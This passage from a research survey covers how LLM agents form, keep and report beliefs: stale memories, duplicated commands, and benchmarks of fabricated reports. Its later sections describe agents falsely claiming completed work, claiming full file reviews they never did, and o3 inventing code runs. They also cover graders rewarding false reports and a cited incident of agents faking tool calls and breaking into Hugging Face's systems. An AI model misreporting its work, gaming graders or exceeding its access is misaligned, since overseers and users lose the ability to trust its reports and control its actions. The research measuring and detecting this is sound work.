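The best-known mistake in that run started instead with a belief from the model's training, which the goals then preserved. The agent spent many hours looking for a drink called TEA to give to a guard, but the item exists only in later remakes of the game. A second run used a prompt instructing the model to ignore its prior knowledge of the game. This prevented some of these errors but may also have kept the agent from using helpful knowledge. The report gives examples without frequencies, and the model is now old, so the report can't show how common the problem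 is today.

Notes shared between agents can spread an error further. Ward (2026) gives a minor example in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*. He recalls reading words close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way" in a coding agent's reasoning. He had made no such decision and wanted the opposite. An earlier agent had apparently written the decision into a shared document under his name. Ward argues that attributing a mistake to a person makes it worse than an ordinary one, because agents learn to defer to human decisions and so don't question it. This is one engineer's recollection, though he says it has happened a few times.

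### Making notes earn their place

Checking where each entry came from would catch some of these errors. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* (2026) splits a summary into entries, retrieves the relevant tool outputs, and uses a model to check whether each entry contains information from those outputs or from the previous summary. It deletes entries that contain only plans or interpretations, which the agent might otherwise mistake for facts. But because the previous summary counts as a source, a false entry that gets through once will count as supported in every later round.

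*EvoBelief* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) sets a higher standard for rules about how an environment works. In its example, an agent expects a compound to survive heating to 120 °C but finds that it breaks down at 100 °C. The system then writes a testable rule with a condition, an action and an expected result. The rule can't affect the agent's plans until it has passed enough separate tests, in different episodes and with different objects. The surprise that prompted the rule is never enough by itself, and a success that came from following the rule doesn't count as new support. If the system finds counterexamples, it narrows, suspends or retires the rule.

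With GPT-5.4, EvoBelief completed 76% of ALFWorld tasks, compared with 45% for the same agent when learned rules could not affect its choices. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 66% and 43%. Part of that advantage comes from having any memory of past results. When every agent also had a memory of what had followed earlier actions, EvoBelief scored 77% with GPT-5.4 and the best alternative, WorldEvolver, scored 72%. The difference was far larger in a simulated reactor laboratory, where agents had to discover numerical laws by experiment. EvoBelief completed 83% of the normal tasks and 58% of the hard ones, while the alternatives completed none. Because the agent has a limited number of actions and experiments use some of them, EvoBelief runs an experiment only if the result could change a decision.

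### When an explicit belief is worth the trouble

The strongest argument against belief-updating software is that Filbry and colleagues found reasoning models playing 20 Questions did as well from a single prompt as with strict software. R1 tends to reconstruct its beliefs from the full history, which supports the same argument. A capable model that can still read all the evidence can often work out the belief when it needs it. Storing the belief as well saves some reasoning, but the model's accuracy depends less on the stored version.

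That argument is much weaker once a summary has left out the evidence, because even perfect reasoning can't recover the times of the calls from "The shipping service is down." Better reasoning does help the model write a better summary, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Pro lost the least under ABBEL.

Computing exact probabilities outside the model is worth the effort mainly when there are few possible states and someone knows how they behave, as in the tiger problem. The evidence that this helps is still thin. Chattopadhayay and Halder used only GPT-4o, and to save money they dropped planned comparisons with an agent that reads its full history and one that reasons step by step.

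For most agents, an easier precaution is to record observations separately from conclusions. "Timeouts at 10:00, 10:10 and 10:20; cause unknown" is only a few words longer than "The shipping service is down", and it lets the agent later recalculate the odds or consider a cause that nobody had thought of. It also includes the time of the last check, which the agent needs to judge whether the note still describes the service.

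## Remembered facts and the present state of the world

A belief is *stale* if it was right when the agent formed it but has since become false.

Suppose the online shop's agent also looks after the stock database. At 10:00 it reads that the shop has 12 blue mugs, on sale until noon, and writes this down. Its note can become wrong in three ways.

The agent's own action may not have the effect it expects. If it sends a command to add a delivery of 40 mugs to the count and the connection times out, the count could be 12 or 52. Someone else may also change the record, for example by buying three mugs. The note can also become wrong as time passes, even if nobody edits the database, as it does when the sale ends at noon.

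The agent can predict the end of the sale if it knows the current time, but it can't predict a customer's purchase. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) lists two further complications: a command may take effect only partly, and a database may keep returning the old value for a while after a change.

### Did the command work?

After the timeout, the obvious step is to read the count again. If it is 52, the command worked, and if it is still 12, the agent can resend the command. Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, tested nine models on problems like this in simulated services, including billing, email and a database, and instructed them to make every action happen exactly once. When a command had taken effect but the confirmation never arrived, the six frontier models, which included GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, usually checked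 before resending and duplicated the command in 0.5% of episodes.

Checking fails if the command is still on its way. The agent reads 12, concludes that the command was lost and sends it again. Both commands then arrive, and the count becomes 92. When commands took effect 90 seconds late, the same six models duplicated them in 56% of episodes. The rate was 74% when the network delivered a single command twice, because the agent saw an ordinary confirmation and had no reason to check.

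More careful checking can't solve the problem of late commands. Li proves this by comparing a lost command with one that will arrive late. Until the late command arrives, the agent reads the same count in both cases. So an agent that would eventually resend the lost command will also resend the late one if the delay is long enough.

An agent can avoid the duplicate by waiting, but only if it knows the longest possible delay. With the 90-second delay, software that waited two minutes before checking got 99% of episodes right. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting for an hour got 84% right and lengthened the average episode to 50 simulated minutes.

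A better solution is an *idempotency key*, a unique label that the agent attaches to a command. The service acts on each label only once, so the agent can safely resend the command with the same label. When Li made every service accept keys, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it when they retried.

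A conditional command, such as "set the count to 52 if it is still 12", can also help. It does nothing if the agent repeats it or if a customer has just bought a mug, so the agent knows to read the count again.

Li caused all these faults deliberately, so the percentages don't show how often agents duplicate actions in ordinary use.

Weaker models often don't check whether a command worked. In *AGIBenchmark*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models tasks in which a command returned an unclear status. The models completed 67 of 180 tasks when the command had worked, about the same as the 70 they completed with clear replies. When it had not worked, they completed only 14. Agents that carry on as if every command had succeeded would produce this pattern. In 235 of the 310 episodes where the unclear status appeared, the agent neither looked up the result nor repeated the command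 successfully. However, three of the models completed no tasks even with clear replies, so some of these failures probably reflect general weakness.

### Orders that had not arrived

A command can also succeed long before it has the effect the agent wants. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), a model runs a simulated vending-machine business by ordering products and telling a second agent to restock the machine. In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet believed that its orders had arrived before they had. The restocking therefore failed, but the model concluded that the whole system had broken down. It searched for emergency contacts, gave formal notice that the business was closing, and later believed that it had shut the business down.

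The same model did well in its best run and identified that it sold more at weekends. Checking its inventory before restocking would have prevented the first mistake.

Much stronger models now run these businesses for longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes a version that lasts a simulated year and adds complications such as delays and dishonest suppliers. *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (Vending Times, August 2026) reports that in the latest test, Claude Opus 5 finished a year of competition with an average balance of $11,182. A model that stayed confused about its deliveries would be unlikely to reach that balance, but the balance doesn't measure how often a model holds false beliefs about them.

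### Records that change during a task

When someone else changes a record, the agent may get no warning, such as an error message or an unclear reply. *EnvOS* (Kadu, Gopal and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulated workplace. In one task, the agent had to use its mail, calendar and a booking site to choose a clinic appointment. After the agent saw a session's location, the software changed it without notice.

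Claude Opus 5 booked none of 16 appointments correctly. With a reminder to verify the session and a link to its record, it booked 2 correctly and followed the link in only one episode. When the confirmation page showed the new location, it booked 15 correctly. The agent could evidently use the new information but rarely looked for it. Showing the location also saved steps, which may have helped because the agent had only 48 actions per task.

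The other task was to approve insurance claims, where the right amount is

approved = min(claimed − deductible, current limit)

Suppose a customer claims $900 on a policy with a $100 deductible. If the policy's limit falls from $1,000 to $600 while the agent is working, the correct payout falls from $800 to $600. Opus 5 got all 10 claims right without help because it looked up the policy again each time. Claude Sonnet 5 got 1 right without help and 9 right when the approval page showed the current policy.

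Opus 5 may have checked again in this task because the instructions mentioned the policy in force at the time of approval. The clinic instructions had no similar cue. If so, a developer could get the model to check more often by stating which facts must be current, but Kadu and colleagues did not test this. Their samples are small, and both tasks come from the same simulated workplace.

Other new benchmarks cover more kinds of change. *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents* (2026) has 352 tasks in 18 environments, where rules, permissions or resource locations change partway through a series of tasks. In *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026), the agent reads an altered file, the software restores the original, and the agent fails if it answers from the altered version.

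### When a user's circumstances change

Most benchmarks for stale beliefs test beliefs about a user's life, not about files or databases. An assistant can re-read a stock count, but it usually can't look up whether its user still cycles to work, so it has to ask or work it out from what the user says.

Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, built 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier fact false without mentioning it. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work every day, and months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The two conversations appear among many unrelated ones, in a history of up to 150,000 tokens. Each scenario has three questions, for 1,200 in total:

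- *State resolution* asks directly whether the old fact still holds, such as whether the user still cycles to work.
- *Premise resistance* takes the old fact for granted, for example by requesting a maintenance plan for the bike the user rides every day.
- *Implicit policy adaptation* mentions neither fact but needs the new one, as in a request for this week's commuting plan.

Some changes are direct, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new apartment in Portland. Others are indirect, like the effect of the broken leg on cycling. The table gives accuracy on direct changes first, then on indirect ones.

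| System | State resolution | Premise resistance | Policy adaptation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 92%, 69% | 30%, 14% | 71%, 55% | 55.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76%, 42% | 4%, 3.5% | 39%, 23% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35%, 9% | 2%, 2% | 29%, 17% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 30%, 9.5% | 0%, 0% | 11%, 1.5% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMem | 91%, 89% | 78%, 75% | 32%, 43% | 68.0% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro did much better than the other models, most of which scored below 25% overall. Four of the five existing memory systems that the researchers tested scored below 10%. Even models that could identify a fact as out of date usually accepted questions that assumed it was still true. All these models are now at least several months old.

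CUPMem, the researchers' prototype, handles changes when it stores a new conversation rather than when it answers a question. A model identifies what may have changed, then reviews old entries on the same subject and on subjects that depend on it (a move could affect commuting, for example). For each entry, the model either keeps it, marks it as stale, replaces it or records that the current value is unknown. The model that answers questions relies on the approved entries and rejects premises that conflict with them.

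This nearly solved state resolution and greatly improved premise resistance, but CUPMem was still worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro at policy adaptation. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (Sun and He, 2026) offers a partial explanation. A list of weekend ideas can depend on the user living in Seattle without naming the city, so a system that checks only the claims in a draft answer will miss the mistake if the user has moved. Sun and He's system also checks whether the draft fits each fact that has changed. With Claude Sonnet 5 writing the answers, it scored 73.6% on STALE, compared with 68.6% for their previous version.

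Some of STALE's official answers are too certain. In one example, a user who had become used to living in Portland later mentions dry heat and a bark scorpion in their boot. The official answer is that the user no longer lives in Portland, but a trip to Arizona would explain the scorpion just as well. In a case like this, a good belief update would leave both possibilities open, and the assistant should probably ask the user.

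### Finding the new fact and using it

An assistant with a large memory normally searches it for entries that resemble the question. When a fact has changed, the assistant can fail because the search misses the new fact, or because the model has the new fact and still uses the old one.

*StaleBench* (Murshed, 2026) tested similarity search on 892 real facts that changed over time, such as which team a cyclist rides for. "Peter Sagan plays for Bora-Hansgrohe" and "Peter Sagan plays for TotalEnergies" are about equally similar to a question about Sagan's current team. The search ranked an outdated version of the fact first for 53% of 468 test questions.

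Sorting the top two results by date put the current version first 92.5% of the time. However, the old version usually stayed in the top five, and one of the two models that answered from these results did worse than it had without the sorting. Murshed also compared two memories that always ranked the same statement first but differed in how often outdated versions followed it. When the models couldn't see the dates, accuracy differed between the two memories by 29.5 percentage points for one model and 65.6 for the other.

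Overwriting the old version would avoid this, but the software has to detect that two statements are about the same fact. A method that matched exact names ranked the current version first 97% of the time when every statement used the full name. The rate fell to 17% when later statements used short forms, such as "Ebrard" for "Marcelo Ebrard".

Poikarayil, Babu and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Is Not Enough*, isolated the other failure, in which a model has the current fact but answers with an outdated one. They gave Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B four numbered statements and told them that higher numbers were newer. With the current fact and three unrelated ones, both models answered all 74 questions correctly. When the researchers replaced one unrelated statement with the outdated version of the fact, accuracy fell to 44.6% for Qwen2.5-7B and 87.8% for Qwen3-14B. In every new error,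 the models gave the outdated answer.

The current facts were often invented, while the outdated ones matched general knowledge. One question listed "Thomas Kyd" as the current author of *The Marriage of Figaro* and Pierre Beaumarchais, the real author, as the outdated one. The models may therefore have relied more on their training than on the text they were given. Both models are small, and Qwen3 answered with reasoning switched off.

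Correcting a fact may also leave behind conclusions the agent drew from it. If the shop's agent noted "enough mugs for the school's order" when the count was 12, that note remains after the count is corrected to 9. In *When Does a Memory Descendant Need Repair?* (2026), answers were 90.7% accurate when such a conclusion stayed in memory after the correction and 99.6% accurate when it was gone.

Outdated memories can even be worse than none. In *TEPA*, Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) ran a test in which the tool that worked for a task changed without notice. After the change, an agent that kept every memory succeeded 21% of the time, compared with 31% for an agent with no memory and 95% for their system, which retires an entry once enough new evidence contradicts it. By their condition, memory does more harm than good when ξη > b, where ξ is the chance that the search returns an outdated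 fact, η is the chance that the agent follows it, and b is the benefit of the memories that are still correct.

But a fixed program made the choices in that test, so the result is little evidence of how language models treat old memories. In a separate test, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered questions with 58.3% accuracy when every fact was kept and 89.0% with TEPA. Simply replacing each old fact with the new one worked as well as TEPA.

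### When to look again

If the agent can look at the thing itself, it doesn't need to decide which memory to trust. Suppose the stock count changes λ times an hour on average, at random moments. The probability that it has changed t hours after the last reading is 1 − e^(−λt). If acting on an outdated count costs L and reading it again costs c, another reading is worthwhile when

(1 − e^(−λt)) × L > c

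Suppose the count changes once every ten hours on average, and promising a mug that is out of stock costs the shop $20. If a database query costs one cent, the agent should recheck the count once its last reading is more than 18 seconds old. If checking means paying someone $5 to count the shelf, it should wait until the last count is almost three hours old. An agent rarely knows the rate of change λ, but cheap checks before costly actions are worthwhile across a wide range of rates.

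Even a fresh reading can be out of date by the time the agent acts. A conditional command is safer because the database checks the count when it makes the change.

Checks also use up steps. Song and Cai (2026), in *Ask the World Before Acting*, tested agents that could use a step to learn the true value of one item they had a belief about. Their method, EnvProbe, chooses items by importance to the task, relevance to the next action, time since the last check and the agent's stated uncertainty. In a simulated world of tools that depend on each other, 43% of the agent's final beliefs were correct with EnvProbe, compared with 31% when it checked at regular intervals.

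Leaving out the agent's stated uncertainty raised the accuracy of its picture of the world to 49%, plausibly because an agent that is confidently wrong is less likely to check. But it cut the share of completed tasks from 20.5% to 8.2%. In the two worlds where objects moved or routes changed, EnvProbe beat regular checks by less than four points. All these results are for GPT-4o mini, a small, old model, so a current agent might use its checks much better.

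Looking again can also mislead an agent if the source is slow to update. In Li's experiments, agents duplicated commands in 28% to 31% of episodes when they could read the result back, but in 13% when they had no way to check it. In the latter case, they usually asked a human operator, who knew what had happened.

### What another look cannot recover

Re-reading shows the agent the present state, which may no longer contain what it needs. Suppose an agent tries to create a folder called "archive" and doesn't notice that the command has failed. It then uses the Unix command `mv` to move ten files there, one at a time. Since the folder doesn't exist, the first move renames a file to "archive", and each later move overwrites the one before. If the agent then lists the directory, it will discover the mistake, but nine files are gone unless there is a backup. The agent needed to check that the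 folder existed before the first move.

Sometimes the answer an agent needs doesn't exist yet. *FinalityBench* (2026) tests agents on payments that take time to settle. The agent can check an authoritative log, which takes five units of simulated time, compared with one for an ordinary reading. If the payment hasn't settled, the log returns "unknown" however often the agent checks. The agent may have to act anyway, because the customer cancels if the goods don't ship by a deadline.

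The present state may also not show why something changed. If the database lists 8 mugs and the shelf holds 12, a colleague may have made a mistake or may have set four aside for a customer. An agent that changes the count to 12 could sell mugs that someone has reserved. The reason might be in an old message or in the agent's notes. If a summary omitted it, the agent will have to ask the colleague.

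## Reporting things that were never observed

If the colleague doesn't answer, the agent should report that it doesn't know why the database lists four fewer mugs than the shelf holds. If it writes "four mugs are reserved for a customer" instead, the shop's staff will probably believe it, because they have no other account of what the agent found. A *fabrication* is a confident statement about the world or the agent's own actions that no observation supports.

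### Four reports of one missing result

Suppose the agent asks the warehouse system how many blue mugs are on the shelf and gets an empty reply. It could then report any of the following.

| What the agent reports | What the report rests on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| "The system didn't reply. It listed 12 this morning and we have sold 3, so there should be 9." | two observations and a subtraction | justified inference |
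| "The system didn't reply. My guess is about 10." | general experience, with a label | labelled guess |
| "The system lists 14." | an earlier reply about red mugs, which the agent mistook for this one | honest error |
| "I checked the system and it lists 9." | nothing | fabrication |

The last report is a fabrication even if there are nine mugs on the shelf, because the agent never received a count. The agent behaves as if it had updated its beliefs on an observation that it made up.

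The staff need the agent's log to tell the last two reports apart. The log contains a source for the 14 but none for the 9. Neither report shows that the agent meant to deceive anyone.

### Inputs, actions, results and completion

Researchers usually call all of these failures "hallucination", but tests of agents separate several kinds:

- *Invented inputs.* The agent gives a tool a value it never saw. Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson (2026), in *Agent-Diff*, describe a run in which Gemini 3 Flash opened a Slack conversation and received its ID. Two steps later it used a different, made-up ID, which Slack rejected.
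- *Invented actions.* The agent reports doing something it didn't do. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, found a coding agent that listed seven places where it had added a tooltip, including a chart button that still had none.
- *Misread results.* The agent gets a real result and reports something else. Another of Yang's agents ran a code checker and kept only the line about having checked 236 files and applied no fixes. It reported "All clean", but a later check found a formatting error.
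- *False claims of completion.* In a calendar task from *Agent-Diff*, gpt-oss-120b planned to delete an old calendar, never did so, and reported that all its tasks were complete.

Each benchmark draws the boundaries differently, and some count ordinary mistakes in arithmetic or planning as hallucinations. Their rates therefore can't be compared directly.

### Freezing the step before the mistake

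An agent may fabricate something in one run and not in the next, which makes the behaviour hard to study. To deal with this, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (*MIRAGE-Bench*, 2025) ran agents in six existing test environments and looked for steps where something had gone wrong and the agent had enough information to notice. They saved everything the agent had at each of these steps, including its instructions, history and latest observation. They then gave each model the same snapshots and asked for the next action.

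In one snapshot, an agent has to send two colleagues their passwords. It has tried to switch from Mike's chat to Mark's, but the click failed and the screen still shows Mike's. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. In another snapshot, a colleague asks which department organised a meeting, which the agent has no way of knowing. DeepSeek's chat model answered "the Engineering department", while Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped to ask the user.

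A language model, o4-mini, classified each action as faithful to the snapshot, incomplete or a hallucination. The table gives the share of hallucinations for three of the models.

| Situation | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A question the agent can't answer | 37% | 32% | 50% |
| An action that had no effect | 21% | 39% | 55% |
| A goal that can't be reached | 46% | 59% | 56% |
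| Unclear or misleading instructions | 20% | 35% | 49% |
| A history of repeated actions | 33% | 35% | 35% |
| A history containing errors | 19% | 31% | 38% |
| A pop-up | 15% | 0% | 0% |
| Overall | 29% | 34% | 42% |

Zhang and colleagues chose situations that tend to cause hallucinations, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. The judge also agreed with human annotators on only 76% of a sample of 160 cases, so small differences between models mean little. All the models tested are old, but one result probably matters most for newer ones: nearly every model had trouble with unreachable goals, and GPT-4o handled them no better than a model with 7 billion parameters.

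### Finding the first faulty step

When an agent's final answer is wrong, a developer needs to know where the error entered. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHallu*, collected 693 runs from seven agent frameworks, 443 of which ended in a plausible but wrong answer. They define the responsible step as the earliest one whose correction would make the final answer right:

t* = min { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ⁽ᵗ⁾) = y* }

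Here y* is the correct answer, y(τ) is the answer run τ produced, and τ⁽ᵗ⁾ is the same run with step t corrected and the later steps redone. Human annotators marked this step in each faulty run and sorted the errors into 14 types.

Gemini 2.5 Pro found the responsible step most often, in 41.1% of cases, compared with 8.7% for random guessing. GPT-5 found it in 32.7%. Tool-use errors were much harder to locate, and the five proprietary models found only 11.6% of them on average. GPT-5 found 4.9%, which is below chance. Some of these errors are tool calls the agent should have made but didn't, so there may be no visibly wrong step to find.

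The test is harder than everyday debugging because Liu and colleagues removed every run on which four language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had agreed about the error. Even the human annotators initially agreed on the step only 78% of the time.

A newer benchmark first tests whether models can tell if an agent run contains an error at all. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models insert false premises, wrong tool inputs or distorted readings of results into real agent runs. Half of the test runs contained such an error, so a detector that always gave the same answer would score 50%. Of the 14 models tested, GPT-5.4 did best in English, with 72.4%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did best in Chinese, with 64.6%. Most of the others scored close to 50% in Chinese. The models' answers almost never expressed uncertainty.

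Training two small models on such examples raised their scores on the benchmark but lowered their scores on agent runs from other sources. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the inserted errors differ too much from natural ones. That would also be a reason to treat the benchmark scores with caution.

### Comparing the report with the system

An agent's claim that it completed a task is easier to check than a chain of reasoning, because the system either changed as requested or didn't. Pysklo and colleagues built copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar and saved their databases before and after each run. Software then compares the two versions and lists every record the agent added, deleted or changed. The agent passes if the list contains everything the task required and nothing else.

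In one task, the agent had to create a hub, a fairly new feature in Box, and add eight files to it. Claude Haiku 4.5, working without documentation, tried an unrelated feature and got back a reply full of empty fields. It then reported that it had created the hub, added the eight files and verified the result. The comparison showed no hub and no added files, and the run scored 0 out of 8. The same model scored 8 out of 8 when it had the documentation.

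This comparison measures whether the task succeeded. Pysklo and colleagues used another language model to classify what the agents had said and done, and it found hallucinations in 36.8% of about 4,000 runs. That figure combines false claims of completion with invented actions, states and tool features, and they give no separate rate for the false claims.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines 1,730 failed customer-service runs by eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In a typical case, an agent tells a customer that a $686 refund is on its way, but the database has no record of it. Agents claimed success in 45% of failed airline tasks and 47% of failed retail tasks. In an older set of runs on AppWorld, where coding agents record either "success" or "fail" when they finish, they recorded "success" in 75.8% of the failures.

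Advani also tested whether language models could spot the false claims by reading the transcripts. Given one false claim of success and one true one, the best judge picked out the false one at most 65% of the time, where chance is 50%. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 83% on tasks it hadn't seen. The judges tended to take confident closing language as evidence that the work was done. The judges included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, so stronger models may do better.

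A false claim of completion doesn't reveal what the agent believed. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) found that simulated robots sometimes reported success before making any progress. They may have misjudged the situation or used the report to end the task. In the opposite case, InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 episodes but failed to report it in 201 of them, mostly because it kept moving around.

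### Claiming to have read the files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on tasks that were long but entirely possible. The agents had to review a set of files, such as a team's backlog, a collection of proofs or the code of a payments service, and report how they had done it. The tools worked, and all the files fitted into the model's context window.

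The researchers counted a file as read if the agent had received at least one line found only in that file. Even so, the agents left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A language model then compared the final report with the list of unread files.

| Model | Runs that reached every file | Incomplete runs: admitted it | Incomplete runs: didn't mention it | Incomplete runs: claimed a full review |
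|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 25% | 2% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 5% | 37% | 58% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 35% | 13% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 41% | 0% | 59% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 24% | 66% | 10% |
| All twelve models | 32% | 20% | 28% | 53% |

Only the last column counts fabrications. An agent that doesn't mention the gap makes no false statement, but it may mislead its user just as badly. Grok-4.6 looks honest if we count only false claims, but much worse if we also count failures to mention the gap.

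The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had reached every file. When an agent had received the lines containing a defect, it reported the defect 83% of the time.

Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make thorough reading laborious, because simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour. The rates are therefore higher than would be expected in agent work generally. Yang and colleagues found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of 435 randomly chosen reports from ordinary coding sessions.

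In ordinary work, agents' false claims tend to overstate results rather than invent actions. Yang and colleagues classified 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted were wrong. Of these, 69% overstated what the work had achieved, and only 13 claims misreported which actions the agent had taken. One agent merged some changes and passed 225 tests, then pushed the result to the wrong repository and reported "Done". The true share of invented actions could be higher, because users may be more likely to notice that a feature doesn't work than that the agent never read a file.

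### What developers measure

The cleanest test for fabrication is to remove what the model is supposed to look at. OpenAI reported in 2025 that when it removed the images from a set of questions about charts, o3 still answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for its successor, GPT-5.

o3 also invented actions. The research organisation Transluce studied a version from before its release and reported in 2025 that the model claimed to have run Python code when it had no tool for doing so. Under questioning, it defended such claims with further inventions, including a laptop on which it said it had run the code. An explanation that an agent gives after the fact can thus be as unsupported as the original claim.

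By 2026, developers were also looking for false reports in agents' work. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in the system cards (safety reports published with each model) for its Claude 5 models, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misbehaviour found in coding in its card for GPT-5.6. In the card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic also acknowledges that the model can pass on claims from its subagents, the agents it assigns parts of a task, without checking them.

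### Training that rewards complete answers

A common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of success. If the grader can't distinguish finished work from a claim to have finished, an agent can earn the reward more easily by making the claim than by doing the work.

Some graders reward false reports as highly as honest ones. *EnvOpt* (2026) describes a task in which an agent had to deliver audio clips, but the tool rejected its attempt. In one run the agent apologised for the error, and in another it claimed to have delivered the clips. Both runs received the full reward because the grader checked only the final state of the system. Advani's judges would be worse graders, because confident closing language raised their completion scores whether or not the task had succeeded.

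There is less direct evidence that such grading causes fabrication. Yang and colleagues cite Qwen-AgentWorld, a model being trained to predict what tools would return. It began adding assurances of success to its predictions, which raised its scores from a judge without making the predictions more accurate. But the model was simulating an environment, not reporting on its own work.

OpenAI blamed o3's false claims on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful, as Smyth and colleagues note, and reduced such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The drop on the missing images from 86.7% for o3 to 9% for GPT-5 fits this account, although the two models differed in many other ways. The remedy does not seem to have carried over to file reviews. When the three later GPT-5.6 models left files unread, they claimed a full review 48% of the time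 and failed to admit the gap 94% of the time. Reviewing a long list of files is tedious rather than impossible, so an agent that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it stopped early.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways training could have this effect, though their study was not designed to test either. The grader may sometimes have rewarded false claims, in which case developers would need to give it access to the agent's log. Or the training tasks may have been so easy that agents always did what they reported. Access to the log would then make no difference, and developers would need harder tasks on which agents are prone to stop early.

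### Tools that fail silently

Another explanation is that the agent doesn't know that its action failed. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) tested this by tampering with web pages and network replies. In one task, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a request to return an item and received a forged confirmation. It declared the task finished without checking the order. Across all the altered tasks, four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every run complete, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed.

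By the definition above, an agent that believes a forged confirmation has made an honest error, because it had an observation that supported its claim. Its mistake was to act without a second check. Silent failures therefore account for many false reports but fewer fabrications.

They also can't explain the worst results. Smyth and colleagues broke no tools, the rejected audio delivery came with an error, and Zhang and colleagues used only snapshots that contained evidence of what had gone wrong. The empty reply Claude Haiku got from Box is an intermediate case, because it was a sign of failure the agent could have followed up.

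Better information helps. When Pysklo and colleagues supplied the documentation for a service, the share of runs with hallucinations fell by 21 percentage points, probably because agents that know the right command get into fewer situations that they have to explain away. An independent check may help even more. In Advani's third customer-service domain, telecom, the simulated customer could inspect the state of the phone, and agents claimed success in only 3% of failures. But telecom tasks differ from airline and retail tasks in other ways, so the check may not be the only reason for the low rate.

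### No record of what the agent read

An agent may also lose track of what it has done. Its tool calls are scattered through a long transcript, so it has to reconstruct which files it opened when it writes the report. Shortening the context can remove the record of those calls, as discussed earlier in relation to summaries.

Agents that had read less than a tenth of the material claimed a full review about as often as those that had read nearly all of it. This suggests that poor bookkeeping isn't the main cause of the false claims. If it were, agents should mostly make them after missing a file or two, since an agent that has opened a few files out of a large set doesn't need an exact list to know that it hasn't finished.

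Bookkeeping probably matters more when an agent delegates, because it may see only its subagents' summaries. When Smyth and colleagues required six models to use subagents, the models reached every file more often. But they failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of the reviews that were still incomplete, depending on the model. The Claude models failed to disclose gaps more often than when they worked alone.

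None of these experiments gave agents an automatic list of the files they had opened, so nobody has measured how much that would help. The evidence for checking reports afterwards is better. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra to split a report into claims and compare each one with the agent's log. It looks for the kinds of error they had found in earlier reports, such as a real test result from an older version of the program.

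| Checking 2,356 claims | False claims caught | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, asked to find unfaithful claims | 60% | 79% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% |

Both methods used the same model and logs, so the improvement comes from telling the model what to look for. In one report, an agent had promised "infinite scroll", but the page it built loaded more items only when the user clicked a button. Only FaithDetector flagged the difference. The people who designed the detector also labelled the claims, which may favour it somewhat.

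FaithDetector can be too strict. One agent reported that installing a program's packages had created a file. The file hadn't existed before, the installation had succeeded, and that kind of installation normally creates the file. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards. The human annotators accepted the claim as a justified inference, like the shop agent's figure of nine mugs, which it worked out from the morning's count.

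Any such check depends on an accurate log. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems. The agents expected a grader to read their transcripts, and at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls. The software that runs the tools should therefore write the log where the agent can't edit it.

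## From a correct belief to a wrong action

An accurate log shows what an agent saw and did, but not whether a bad result came from a wrong belief, a poor choice, or neither. In the tiger problem, even an agent that waits for a second sound from the left before opening the right-hand door will occasionally meet the tiger.

### Splitting the loss in two

A fair judgment of a choice compares it with the alternatives, given what the agent believed at the time. Okcu and colleagues do this with two quantities. Write Q(s, a) for what action a is worth in state s. If an agent with belief b takes action a, its *belief-action gap* is

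L = max_a′ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a′) − Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a)

This is how much worse the agent's action is than the best action according to its own belief. The *value of perfect information*, an idea that goes back to Ronald Howard's work in the 1960s, is

I = Σₛ b(s) max_a′ Q(s, a′) − max_a′ Σₛ b(s) Q(s, a′)

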